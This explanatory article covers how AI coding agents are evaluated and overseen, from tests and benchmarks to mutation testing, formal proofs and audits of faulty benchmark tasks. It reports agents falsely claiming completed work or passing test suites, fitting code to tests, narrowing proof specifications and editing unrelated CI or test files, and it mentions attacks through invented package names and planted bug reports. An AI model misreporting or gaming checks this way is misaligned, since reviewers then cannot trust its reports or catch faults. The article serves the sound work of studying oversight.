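# Evaluation and oversight of AI coding agents

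## Coding agents and what can be checked

An AI coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads and changes the files of a software project, runs commands, and can continue for many steps before it returns a result as finished work. Before agents, programmers asked a chatbot for a short snippet and pasted the answer into their editor. Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked this way from 2023 to 2025, according to its *When AI builds itself*. Programmers at least saw the code they pasted, but nobody needs to look at the code an agent writes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

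Someone still has to check whether the work is good. Some methods for doing this are ordinary software practice, such as tests and code review, and others came from research on AI safety and responsible AI.

### One small task

Take a shop's invoicing program. Its repository, the folder that holds the project's files together with the history of every change to them, contains this function:

```
def parse_date(text):
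    month, day, year = text.split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

A developer asks a coding agent, "parse_date crashes on European dates, please fix it." The function works for American customers, who write the month first. But when a customer in Spain enters 31/12/2025, it reads 31 as the month and crashes.

A coding agent has two parts, a language model and an ordinary program around it that developers call the harness. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. Since the model can only produce text, it uses a tool by writing a short structured message, such as one naming a file to open. The harness opens the file, adds the contents to the record of the session, and sends the whole record back to the model, which writes its next message. The agent works by repeating this cycle, sometimes a dozen times and sometimes several hundred.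 The full record of messages, commands, edits, and outputs is called the trajectory.

For the date parser, the agent might first search the repository for the function's name. It finds the function, one place in the program that calls it, and a file of unit tests. A unit test runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. An existing test checks that 12/31/2025 gives the last day of the year. The agent rewrites the function, adds a unit test for 31/12/2025, and runs all the tests. One fails because of a typo. The error message goes into the record, the agent corrects the line, and all the tests pass on the next run.

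The agent has now produced a patch, also called a diff, which is the set of lines it proposes to remove and add. It submits the patch and a description as a pull request, a proposed change that is put up for review before it enters the main codebase. Finally, it writes a summary for the developer. The summary contains no tool request, so the loop stops.

Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the program and runs the project's automatic checks on every proposed change. According to the summary of the team's practice in @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, the checks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cover style rules, data types, tests on several platforms, and packaging, and a failure blocks the change. If CI passes, a maintainer (someone with the authority to accept or refuse changes) can merge the patch into the program, and everyone else on the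 project then builds on it.

### The patch, the actions and the account

A developer reviewing a coding agent's finished pull request can check the patch, the actions the agent took to produce it, and the agent's account of its work. Any one of these can be faulty while the other two look fine.

Suppose the new function tries the month first and, when that fails, tries the day first. The date 31/12/2025 now works. The agent edited only the two files it needed to, and its summary describes the change exactly. But 03/04/2025 from the Spanish customer still comes out as 4 March when she meant 3 April. The same happens on the first twelve days of every month, except when the day and month are the same number, which makes 132 days a year. The old code had this fault too, but it also crashed on later days of the month. Those crashes were the only sign of the fault, and the patch has removed them.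 No function can determine from the text alone which order the customer meant, so a sound fix has to get the customer's country from somewhere else in the program.

The agent might write that sound fix but first try to install a date-handling package whose name it has made up. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that attackers watch for such invented names and register malicious packages under them. Installing one can run the attacker's code on the developer's machine. If the agent then finds the package useless, removes it, and writes the fix without it, the patch will show no trace of the package. The agent's summary may mention it truthfully, but only briefly.

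Wu and colleagues treat code and actions as separate things to check because a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without changing the patch. Among the 203 agent users they surveyed in August and September 2026, 56% inspected diffs but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The respondents came through LinkedIn and a paid panel and described their own habits, so the percentages are rough, though the gap between them is wide.

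The agent's account of its work can also be false when the patch is sound and the actions were harmless. For example, the summary might claim that the full test suite passed when the agent ran only the tests for the date parser. A reviewer who believes this will skip the full run, and will probably skip it again on a later patch, when it would have caught a fault. In practice, a false account often comes with an unfinished patch. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often met agents that claimed completion while parts were missing or broken.

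The agent's description of its changes is also the shortest thing to read, so reviewers may be tempted to read only that. Agents routinely change files unrelated to the request, such as CI settings or other tests, and reviewers focused on the requested change overlook them. OWASP calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding. It gives no counts, so the ranking is a practitioner's judgement, but the ranking doesn't affect its advice that reviewers should read every changed file and never approve a change based on the description alone.

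Different checks cover different parts of the work. Unit tests check only the patch. The trajectory shows the invented package and whether the full test run took place, but a reader could read all of it without thinking of 3 April.

### Two kinds of error

When the tests pass the patch that misreads 3 April, the result is a false acceptance, meaning that a check has passed a defective change. A false rejection occurs when a check fails a sound change. For example, suppose the project's test calls the new function with a setting named `day_first`, but the agent, which was never told what name to use, has written an equally good function that calls the setting `european`. The test fails only because the names differ.

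The false acceptance rate is the share of defective changes that a check lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound changes that it turns away. A maintainer usually wants to know something else, namely how much of what got in is bad, and this depends also on what arrives. Write *d* for the share of incoming patches that are defective, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. The defective share of the accepted patches is then

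*d·a* / (*d·a* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)).

Suppose 20 of 100 patches are defective, and a check passes a quarter of the defective ones and rejects a tenth of the sound ones. It accepts 5 bad patches and 72 good ones, so 6.5% of the accepted patches are bad. If 40 of the 100 are defective, the same check accepts 10 bad patches and 54 good ones, so nearly 16% are bad. A test suite that worked well enough for one team's code may therefore accept a much higher share of bad patches when a less careful author, human or machine, starts submitting them.

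Requiring a second check reduces false acceptances only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses, and it adds false rejections of its own. Tests written by the agent that wrote the patch are a poor second check because they tend to miss the same errors. The agent's test for 31/12/2025, for example, rests on the same misunderstanding as its patch (that the crash was the problem). OWASP makes the stronger claim that a passing suite from the agent that wrote the code provides "no independent assurance".

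### Evaluation and oversight

Evaluation measures an agent before or outside its actual use. Oversight means checking and correcting the agent while people rely on its work. The same unit test can be used for both, and much confusion comes from treating a result from one as a result from the other.

To evaluate an agent on the date parser, a researcher would give it the bug report and the repository as it stood before a person fixed the bug, run the tests on the agent's patch, record the result, and discard the patch. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, works this way, using real bug reports and tests from open-source projects. The researcher can compare the agent's patch with the human fix and repeat the task many times, and no harm is done if the agent damages its copy of the files.

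The maintainer of the invoicing program has one patch to judge, no known correct answer to compare it with, and customers waiting. She can ask what the change is for, refuse a command before it runs, or send the patch back, which the researcher doesn't do. Her mistakes also do more harm, because a bad patch accepted in oversight puts wrong dates on invoices, while one accepted in an evaluation inflates a score. Evaluation results can help her decide how closely to watch an agent and on what sort of task, but an agent that gets 95 tasks in 100 right doesn't flag the five it gets wrong.

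### Methods from outside software

A behavioural audit of a coding agent is a systematic test of how the agent acts across designed or recorded situations, based on its trajectories. The method goes back to field experiments on discrimination, in which social scientists sent employers job applications that differed only in a detail such as the applicant's name, then compared the replies. Researchers later applied the idea to algorithms whose workings they could not inspect, varying the input and observing what the system did.

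Red-teaming generally means taking an adversary's position and searching for inputs that make a system do harm. The name comes from military exercises in which some officers play the enemy. Computer security adopted the term for authorised break-ins, and AI companies then began paying people to try to get harmful answers from chatbots.

The term "human feedback" comes from machine learning. People can often tell which of two outputs is better without being able to write down a rule for "better", so researchers trained models on people's choices instead. The term now covers ratings, comparisons, edits and accept-or-reject decisions, whether developers use them to measure a model or to train it.

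When applied to chatbots, these methods deal with text that a person reads. A computer can execute code, which mostly makes code easier to check than prose. A checker can run a date parser on ten thousand dates, for example. But code can also do harm when it runs, even if nobody has read it. OWASP lists build scripts, installation scripts and CI settings among the files that run automatically, in trusted environments and with elevated privileges, once someone has merged them.

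Errors in code can also last longer than a bad chatbot answer, because other parts of the program come to depend on a merged patch. A patch that misreads invoice dates, for example, can leave a year of wrong dates in the accounts. A change can also affect the agent's own later behaviour. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session, so a careless or malicious edit to that file affects every later session.

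The agent also takes actions while it writes, so an audit that looks only at the final patch misses the invented package. Someone other than the user can attack through the bug reports and web pages the agent reads, since anyone may have written them. Human feedback also becomes less reliable. A person comparing two patches for the date parser doesn't see the commands the agent ran to produce them, and may well prefer the wrong patch because it is shorter, unless they happen to think of 3 April.

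### How much there is to check

In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in April that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that by October he was calling the number "like meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code. Anthropic states in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

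Both companies sell these tools and did their own counting. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution" and that no third party has verified the figure. Anthropic's figure for May was over 80%, counted in lines merged to production, so the rise since then may partly reflect a change of measure. Shares reported elsewhere have been lower. A study published in *Science* in January, cited by Fortune (2026), found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions on GitHub from the United States.

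The volume of changes matters more to reviewers than the share. @IT reports that the number of changes merged each day into Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each change, May's volume would require about 52 people working full time, and September's would require 625, more than a tenth of the 5,300 employees Infobae reports for the company. Anthropic does not review its code that way, and it had already called human review a new bottleneck when it published its May figures.

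Other developers report the same problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce. LinearB, a firm that measures software teams, compared 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations and found that those from agents waited more than five times as long for review as the rest. LinearB sells a product meant to relieve the problem, so its figure needs some caution. One cause, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, which reports on the study, is that when an agent opens a pull request on its own, there may be no particular person responsible for getting it reviewed.

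## Tests as a definition of correct code

When reviewers cannot read everything that agents submit, tests determine much of what gets merged, and they also determine nearly every published score for a coding agent. In both cases "correct" comes to mean "passes these tests", which is a good definition only if the tests are good.

Researchers used to score generated code by how closely its text resembled a human solution. This works badly because two correct programs can look very different, and a single wrong character can break a program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on a standard measure of text similarity, so they ran the code and tested it instead. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short Python problems, each with a handful of unit tests, and a solution counts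 as correct if it passes all of them.

### The test oracle problem

A test needs an input and a test oracle, which is some way to decide whether the output is right. Inputs are usually easy to get. The shop's logs, for example, hold thousands of dates that customers have typed, and the new date parser could process them all in a second. But the logs don't record which day each customer meant, so there is nothing to compare the results with. The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the right output for an input without already having a correct program.

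Several methods partly solve this problem. A person can work out a few expected answers by hand. A tester can check only for crashes, which requires no expected answers, but this misses the parser turning 3 April into 4 March, because the parser doesn't crash. Another program that does the same job can supply answers, if one exists and is correct.

Even the solutions that researchers treat as correct contain mistakes. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One of them, a function that checks dates, rejects the 31st of every month because it is missing a pair of brackets. None of the problem's tests exposed the error.

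### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks judge correctness with tests from a project's history. A developer who fixes a bug usually adds or changes tests in the same pull request. The benchmarks classify the project's tests by running them on the code before and after the fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, and they check for the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that an agent's patch hasn't broken existing behavior. An agent resolves the task if its patch passes every test in both groups.

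For the date parser, the test for 31/12/2025 is fail-to-pass and the older test for 12/31/2025 is pass-to-pass. The patch that guesses the order of day and month passes both, because neither test contains an ambiguous date like 03/04/2025.

The lists can be very short. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a task from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger changes, where the agent must make a music server track the image files for each album. Among other things, the server must collect the filenames, store them in a new database column, and rescan the music already in its library. The fail-to-pass list contains one test, which checks only that the server collects the filenames, and the pass-to-pass list is empty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a patch that never creates the column, so the server has nowhere to store the filenames, but the benchmark counted the task as solved. The project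 already had database tests that fail on this patch, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

### Several attempts at one problem

A language model can give a different answer each time, so researchers often run it several times on each problem. The usual score, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. If the model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them pass, then

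pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* all fail. Researchers average the result over all the problems in the benchmark.

Suppose an agent makes 10 attempts at the date parser and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose 5 attempts from the 10 and 21 ways to choose 5 from the 7 failures, so the score is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Estimating pass@5 from the pass rate of 0.3, as 1 − 0.7⁵, gives only 0.83. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased, and on average its result is too low.

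Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of *k* attempts, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. The score of 0.92 helps only someone who can tell which attempt is right. A developer who has five patches and no way to tell them apart will pick a passing one 30% of the time, the same as if she had asked for one patch.

They also measured how much the method of choosing among attempts matters. One of their models solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single attempt per problem. When they generated 100 attempts per problem and used the benchmark's own tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the attempt the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, an improvement less than a fifth as large.

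Repeated attempts also make weak tests more likely to accept a wrong patch. Suppose an agent cannot do a task, and the tests accept 5% of wrong patches. If the attempts are independent, pass@1 is 5% and pass@20 is 64%, and every one of those successes is a false acceptance. The same thing happens in ordinary use when a developer lets an agent keep trying until the tests pass.

### An early demonstration that thin tests inflate scores

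In 2023 Liu and colleagues measured how many wrong answers passed HumanEval's tests. They used a system called EvalPlus to raise the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.

EvalPlus prompted ChatGPT with the reference solution to generate about 30 difficult inputs per problem. It then made small changes to those inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had roughly a thousand more. The expected answers came from the reference solutions, which Liu and colleagues had rewritten and tested. Some inputs make no sense for a given problem, such as a negative length, so they also specified the valid inputs by hand for 83 of the problems.

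GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. One of ChatGPT's wrong answers was a function that should return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, which keeps no order. On HumanEval's few small examples, the elements happened to come out in the right order.

The larger test suite also changed the ranking. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests outscored it on the larger suite. A small test suite may therefore be unreliable even for comparing two models.

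Those models are long obsolete and the size of the drop is out of date, but researchers still use the enlarged benchmark. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports pass@1 on it.

### Looking for the missing test after the patch arrives

EvalPlus created its tests without using the answers they would check. A test suite prepared this way covers only the mistakes that a person or program predicts. TestJack, a tool Yao and colleagues published in October 2026, starts with patches that have already passed and searches each one for a requirement it breaks.

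They compare three sets of behaviour. What the benchmark's tests check is a subset of what the task requires, which is a subset of what the reference solution does. For the date parser, the tests check two dates. The task requires the right day for every customer, including the Spanish customer who means 3 April. The reference solution does this and may also ignore stray spaces around the date, which nobody asked for. A patch that passes the tests can still be defective, but only in behaviour that the task requires and the tests don't check. Handling stray spaces differently from the reference solution is not a defect.

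TestJack therefore looks for what Yao and colleagues call a witness test, which checks something the task requires, passes on the reference solution, and fails on the agent's patch. A test that expects 3 April when a Spanish customer types 03/04/2025 would be a witness against the guessing patch. The test must pass on the reference solution because the language model that writes it may get the expected answer wrong, and it must check something the task requires so that the agent isn't faulted over an irrelevant detail such as stray spaces.

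A language model with tools, the audit agent, does the search in five steps:

1. It sets up three copies of the repository, one with the agent's patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither. Any benchmark test that passes on the unpatched copy cannot show that the agent made the requested change.
2. It breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes, for each one, if the benchmark's tests cover it and if the patch implements it.
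3. It looks for weak points in the patch. These include code that the tests never run, signs that the agent fitted its code to the tests, and ordinary defects.
4. For every suspected defect it writes a test, which must fail on the patch and pass on the reference solution.
5. It writes a report that gives the cause of each defect, the requirement it breaks, and the reason the benchmark's tests missed it.

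A second model, the reviewer agent, then compares each new test with the task description and discards those that require behavior the description doesn't specify. If the patch fails at least one of the remaining tests, TestJack counts it as refuted.

One of its examples comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks written from scratch. The task was to add stepped slices to a programming language's interpreter. A stepped slice selects items from a list at regular intervals. For example, `a[::-1]` selects every item from last to first. The benchmark's tests assign a separate list to such a slice, as in `a[::-2] = [50, 30, 10]`, and the agent's patch handles this correctly.

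But suppose `a` is [10, 20, 30] and the program runs `a[::-1] = a`, which should reverse the list. The patch copies the items one at a time within the same list, so it first overwrites the 30 at the end with 10. When it later copies the last item to the front, that item is already 10, so the result is [10, 20, 10]. A test of this one assignment was enough to show that the patch was wrong.

### How far to trust the refutations

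Yao and colleagues ran TestJack on 4,487 passing attempts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at tasks from five benchmarks. It refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%). This lowered the share resolved from 50.6% to 33.2% of all 8,862 attempts, including those that had already failed.

The total depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 1,240 of the refutations at a rate of 43.5%. Without it, TestJack refuted 305 of 1,639 passing attempts, or 18.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened, the rate was 7.6%. DeepSWE's tasks are long, and its rate may be higher because they contain more requirements to miss. Careless tests don't explain the difference, because DeepSWE's makers wrote theirs by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old pull requests.

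TestJack also relies on the reference solution being correct. If the reference solution breaks a requirement, a correct test of that requirement fails on it, and TestJack discards the test. TestJack will miss some defects for this reason, and others because the audit agent never looks for them.

The other weak point is that language models decide what the task requires. This is easy when the description states a requirement outright, but descriptions leave out what their writers expect any reader to assume. For these unstated requirements, Yao and colleagues look at how the other models behave. If more than half of the models with passing attempts at a task mostly fail the new test, the researchers blame the description and don't count the failure against any model.

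One DeepSWE task shows why they need such a rule. The task is to add a flag that records whether a scrolling text window is "following" the newest entry, but the instructions don't define the flag for a window whose automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution reports false in that case, while all 30 attempts that TestJack examined reported true, which is an equally sensible reading.

The rule can also allow real mistakes. The developer who asked an agent to fix the crash on European dates never mentioned 3 April. If most models wrote the guessing patch, TestJack would classify her request as ambiguous and accept the patch, though her customers would still get the wrong date. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may misread a request in the same way, or may recognise a requirement but skip it because they get no credit for untested behaviour.

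The count seems to depend heavily on such judgements. A reduced version of TestJack audits at most three attempts per task, then runs the resulting tests on all the other attempts at that task. On three of the benchmarks, it refuted 1,863 attempts, compared with 1,265 for the full audit, and the full audit agreed with fewer than half of the 1,863. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. The examples leave little doubt that many passing patches are defective, but the "one in three" figure is a model's estimate for a particular mix of tasks.

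### Coverage and mutation testing

TestJack's third step uses techniques that programmers developed long before there were coding agents. The guessing patch is a convenient way to compare them. Its code might look like this:

```
def parse_date(text):
    first, second, year = map(int, text.split("/"))
    if first <= 12:
        return date(year, first, second)   # month first
    return date(year, second, first)       # day first
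```

Branch coverage measures how many of the alternative paths through a program the tests run. It is easy to measure, since a tool only has to record what happens during a normal test run. Low coverage is a useful warning. In the music server task, the benchmark's test ran only 6.7% of the lines the agent added. High coverage is much weaker evidence, because a test can run a line without checking its result. The tests for 12/31/2025 and 31/12/2025 give the function above 100% branch coverage, but it still gets 3 April wrong.

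Mutation testing asks if the tests would notice a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant. A mutant that survives points to behaviour that no test pins down. Here are two mutants of the third line:

```
if first < 12:     # killed: the test for 12/31/2025 now crashes
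if first == 12:    # survives: both tests still pass
```

To kill the second mutant, a developer needs a new test with a date whose first number is below 12. If she chooses 02/14/2025, which can only mean 14 February, she learns nothing about the fault. If she chooses 03/04/2025, she has to decide which day it means. An automatic test generator might record the code's current answer, 4 March, as the expected one, and the resulting test would kill the mutant but require the wrong answer.

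The main drawback of mutation testing is the computing time it takes, since a thousand mutants can require a thousand runs of the test suite. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, and a person can waste time trying to write tests that catch them.

Liu and colleagues' results give a rough comparison of these techniques. From their enlarged suite they selected the fewest tests that still ran all the same branches, and separately the fewest that still killed all the same mutants. Each selection, combined with HumanEval's own tests, came to about 11 tests per problem. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests, 86.0% on the coverage selection, 82.9% on the mutation selection and 76.2% on the full suite. The mutation selection caught more of GPT-4's errors than the coverage selection, but fewer than half of those the full suite caught. For some weaker models, it caught no more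 errors than the coverage selection. A third selection, made up of tests that had caught other models' wrong answers, did best. It had about 14 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.7% on it, which supports TestJack's approach of learning from real mistakes.

### Many inputs at once

Property-based testing replaces expected answers with a rule that must hold for every input. The developer writes the rule, and a tool generates inputs and tries to break it. Suppose that the parser also receives the customer's country, and that the program has a function `write_date` that writes a date the way people in that country do. With Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, the developer could write:

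```
@given(dates(), sampled_from(["US", "ES"]))
def test_round_trip(day, country):
    text = write_date(day, country)
    assert parse_date(text, country) == day
```

The test picks a day, writes it in the American or Spanish style, reads it back, and checks that the day is the same. It avoids the oracle problem because it starts from the right answer. If the tool picked days and countries evenly, the guessing patch would fail on about 18% of examples, so a run of 100 would almost certainly expose it. The tool then searches for a simpler input that still fails, which makes the fault easier to understand.

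The difficult part is thinking of a good rule. "The parser never crashes on a valid date" is also a property, and the guessing patch satisfies it. The round-trip test can also miss the bug, because if `write_date` ignores the country too and always writes the month first, the two errors cancel out and the test passes.

Fuzzing uses even less knowledge of what the program should do. A fuzzer feeds the program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and usually watches for crashes and hangs. Some fuzzers also record which branches each input reaches and keep the inputs that reach new ones. A fuzzer would have quickly found the original crash on 31/12/2025, but not the misread dates in the patched version. Fuzzing takes computing time, and somebody has to separate the crashes that matter from those caused by inputs no customer would type.

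Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so each acts as an oracle for the other. EvalPlus used it to check generated code against reference solutions. The method can check thousands of inputs without anyone writing expected outputs, but it needs a second program and misses any mistake the two share.

It also turns up differences that don't matter, and someone has to sort through them. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier tool, PatchDiff, that compared agents' patches with reference solutions on SWE-bench. Reviewers examined cases where the two behaved differently. They could confirm that the patch was wrong in only 28.6% of these cases, and they could not settle most of them either way.

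### Checking code without running it

Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. A type checker can detect that one part of the invoicing program passes a number to `parse_date` where the function needs text. Other tools look for variables that were never set, or for text from a web form that reaches a database command unchecked. These tools need no test inputs and can find faults on paths that no test runs. Their main drawback is false alarms, because they often cannot determine whether a suspicious path can occur in practice. They also look for general kinds of mistake, so they have no rule about Spanish customers, and the guessing patch has no type errors.

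Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. A developer or an agent writes a specification consisting of a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the required result. A proof checker then confirms that whenever the precondition holds and the code finishes running, the postcondition holds too. Showing that the code always finishes requires a separate proof. A proof covers every input that the precondition allows, whereas tests cover only the inputs they run.

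But a proof only shows that the code meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. A proof checker would accept a proof that the guessing patch returns a valid date for every valid date text. That postcondition is too weak because it doesn't require the date to be the one the customer meant.

In September 2026, Zhai, Chen and colleagues tested this problem in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*. For each of 12 HumanEval problems, they prepared a sound package containing a program, its specification and a proof. They then copied each package and planted a defect in the copy. The proof checker accepted all 24 packages, including the 12 with defects.

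In three of the 12 defective packages, the postcondition was too weak. In three others, the proof relied on a step that nobody had justified, and one such step skipped the faulty code and asserted the right result. In another three, the proof was about a program that differed from the real one. The last three used incorrect rules for how Python behaves. Earlier in the project, a rule of this kind was wrong by accident. It gave the remainder of 7 divided by −3 as 1, but Python gives −2.

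Zhai and colleagues then asked the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to audit each package without telling it which ones were defective. It found 10 of the 12 defects. The other two audits produced no report because the provider ran out of capacity, and the model found those defects too when the researchers repeated the audits. It accepted all 12 sound packages. With only 12 planted defects, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 76%, and defects that arise naturally may be harder to spot. The results are stronger evidence that a successful proof can hide a defect than that a model will reliably find it.

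Proof also takes a lot of time and work. For HumanEval problems, which people can solve in a few lines, the researchers allowed an hour by default for building a proof, and up to two hours after repeated attempts. They also needed more than 2,000 lines of rules to describe the part of Python that those problems use.

Agents sometimes weaken a specification without anyone planting a defect. In another experiment, Zhai and colleagues asked agents to write specifications for small programs in a language where some familiar symbols had swapped meanings, so that a minus sign meant addition. Some agents proved their claims only for inputs of zero or below, leaving out the positive numbers the task required. Without special guidance, 31 of 124 attempts excluded inputs they should have covered, and with guidance, 26 of 124 did. The strange language probably made this more common than it would be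 in Python. The proof checker doesn't reject a claim for being too narrow, so the researchers found these omissions by checking each precondition against a list of inputs it had to allow.

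## What a benchmark score shows

When a company releases a coding model, it usually announces the share of a benchmark's tasks that the model solved, and customers use this figure to choose their tools. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model. The director is using a benchmark result to predict how well the model will handle the company's own bugs. Benchmark validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A score that is good evidence that one model beats another can still be poor evidence of what either will do for a particular company.

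To get from "the agent scored 80%" to "it can do 80% of such work", the director needs four premises:

1. The tasks are fair, meaning that a competent programmer could solve them from the information the agent receives.
2. The agent did not see the answers in training.
3. The tests pass sound patches and fail defective ones.
4. A patch that passes is good enough for a maintainer to accept.

When these premises fail, the score can be too high or too low. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 15 of them unfair, and an agent writes correct patches for 60 of the 85 fair ones. Its success rate on fair tasks is 71%, but if it fails every unfair task, it scores only 60%. If the tests are also weak and accept 10 of its 25 defective patches for fair tasks, the score rises to 70%, which is close to 71% only because the two errors nearly cancel. If the agent also remembers from training what 10 of the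 unfair tasks require, it scores 80%.

### Building the SWE-bench family

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request posted on the project's page), and the agent never sees the tests that came with the human fix.

The developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so some tests failed patches that correctly fixed the bug another way. Other tests failed only because of the operating system or Python version, and some issues were too vague to act on. In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set in its best open-source harness, compared with 16% of the original. Much of that rise probably came from removing tasks that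 no one could pass, though the screening may also have removed some hard but fair tasks.

The tasks that survived screening are an unusual sample of programming work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, note that 87% are bug fixes and that the reviewers expected about 90% to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Screening also favours clearly written requests with one obvious solution. The request to fix `parse_date` might not have passed, because it doesn't say what to do about 3 April. So even a perfect score would mostly be evidence of the ability to fix small, well-described bugs in well-known Python projects.

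Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 to cover larger changes. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, note that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded trivial edits, and their reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. They built each task from the versions of a project immediately before and after a change. People then wrote a description of the problem, a list of requirements based on the tests and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests call. An agent on Pro should therefore not fail for choosing the name `european` when the test expects `day_first`.

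SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks in three sets. The 731 tasks in the first set are publicly available. Scale keeps 858 similar tasks secret to check later whether models have overfitted to the public set. The other 276 come from private code that Scale bought from startups, and it publishes only the scores for these. In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the best models at the benchmark's release scored around 23% on the public tasks, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

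On all of these benchmarks, the score reflects both the model and its harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% in a harness that offers only a command line and 50.7% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Scores announced by different companies may differ by that much even if neither model is better.

### Faulty tasks

OpenAI audited Verified in February 2026 and Pro in July, and after each audit it advised other developers to stop relying on the benchmark.

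OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the February audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark's 500, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gives 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark. If no agent could pass those 82 tasks without cheating, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

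OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the July audit of all 731 public Pro tasks. An automated filter screened the instructions, tests and models' attempts for each task, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then examined the flagged tasks. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the repository several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This group found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither group examined the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so both counts omit any faults in them.

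The faults fall into four main types.

- Overly strict tests require details that the task never mentions. One Verified task asks the code-checking tool pylint to use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the human fix but not in the request, so a working patch that calls it something else fails.
- Underspecified prompts leave out behaviour that the tests check. The pull request behind a task from sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate bugs in one function. The task describes one of them. Agents often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.
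- Low-coverage tests check too little. In a Pro task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of the tests supply an email address.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests. A Pro task about tables of contents gives examples of the required output with one leading space, and the hidden tests expect two.

In the February audit, OpenAI used the term "narrow" tests for strict tests and "wide" tests for underspecified prompts. Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other three faults lower them.

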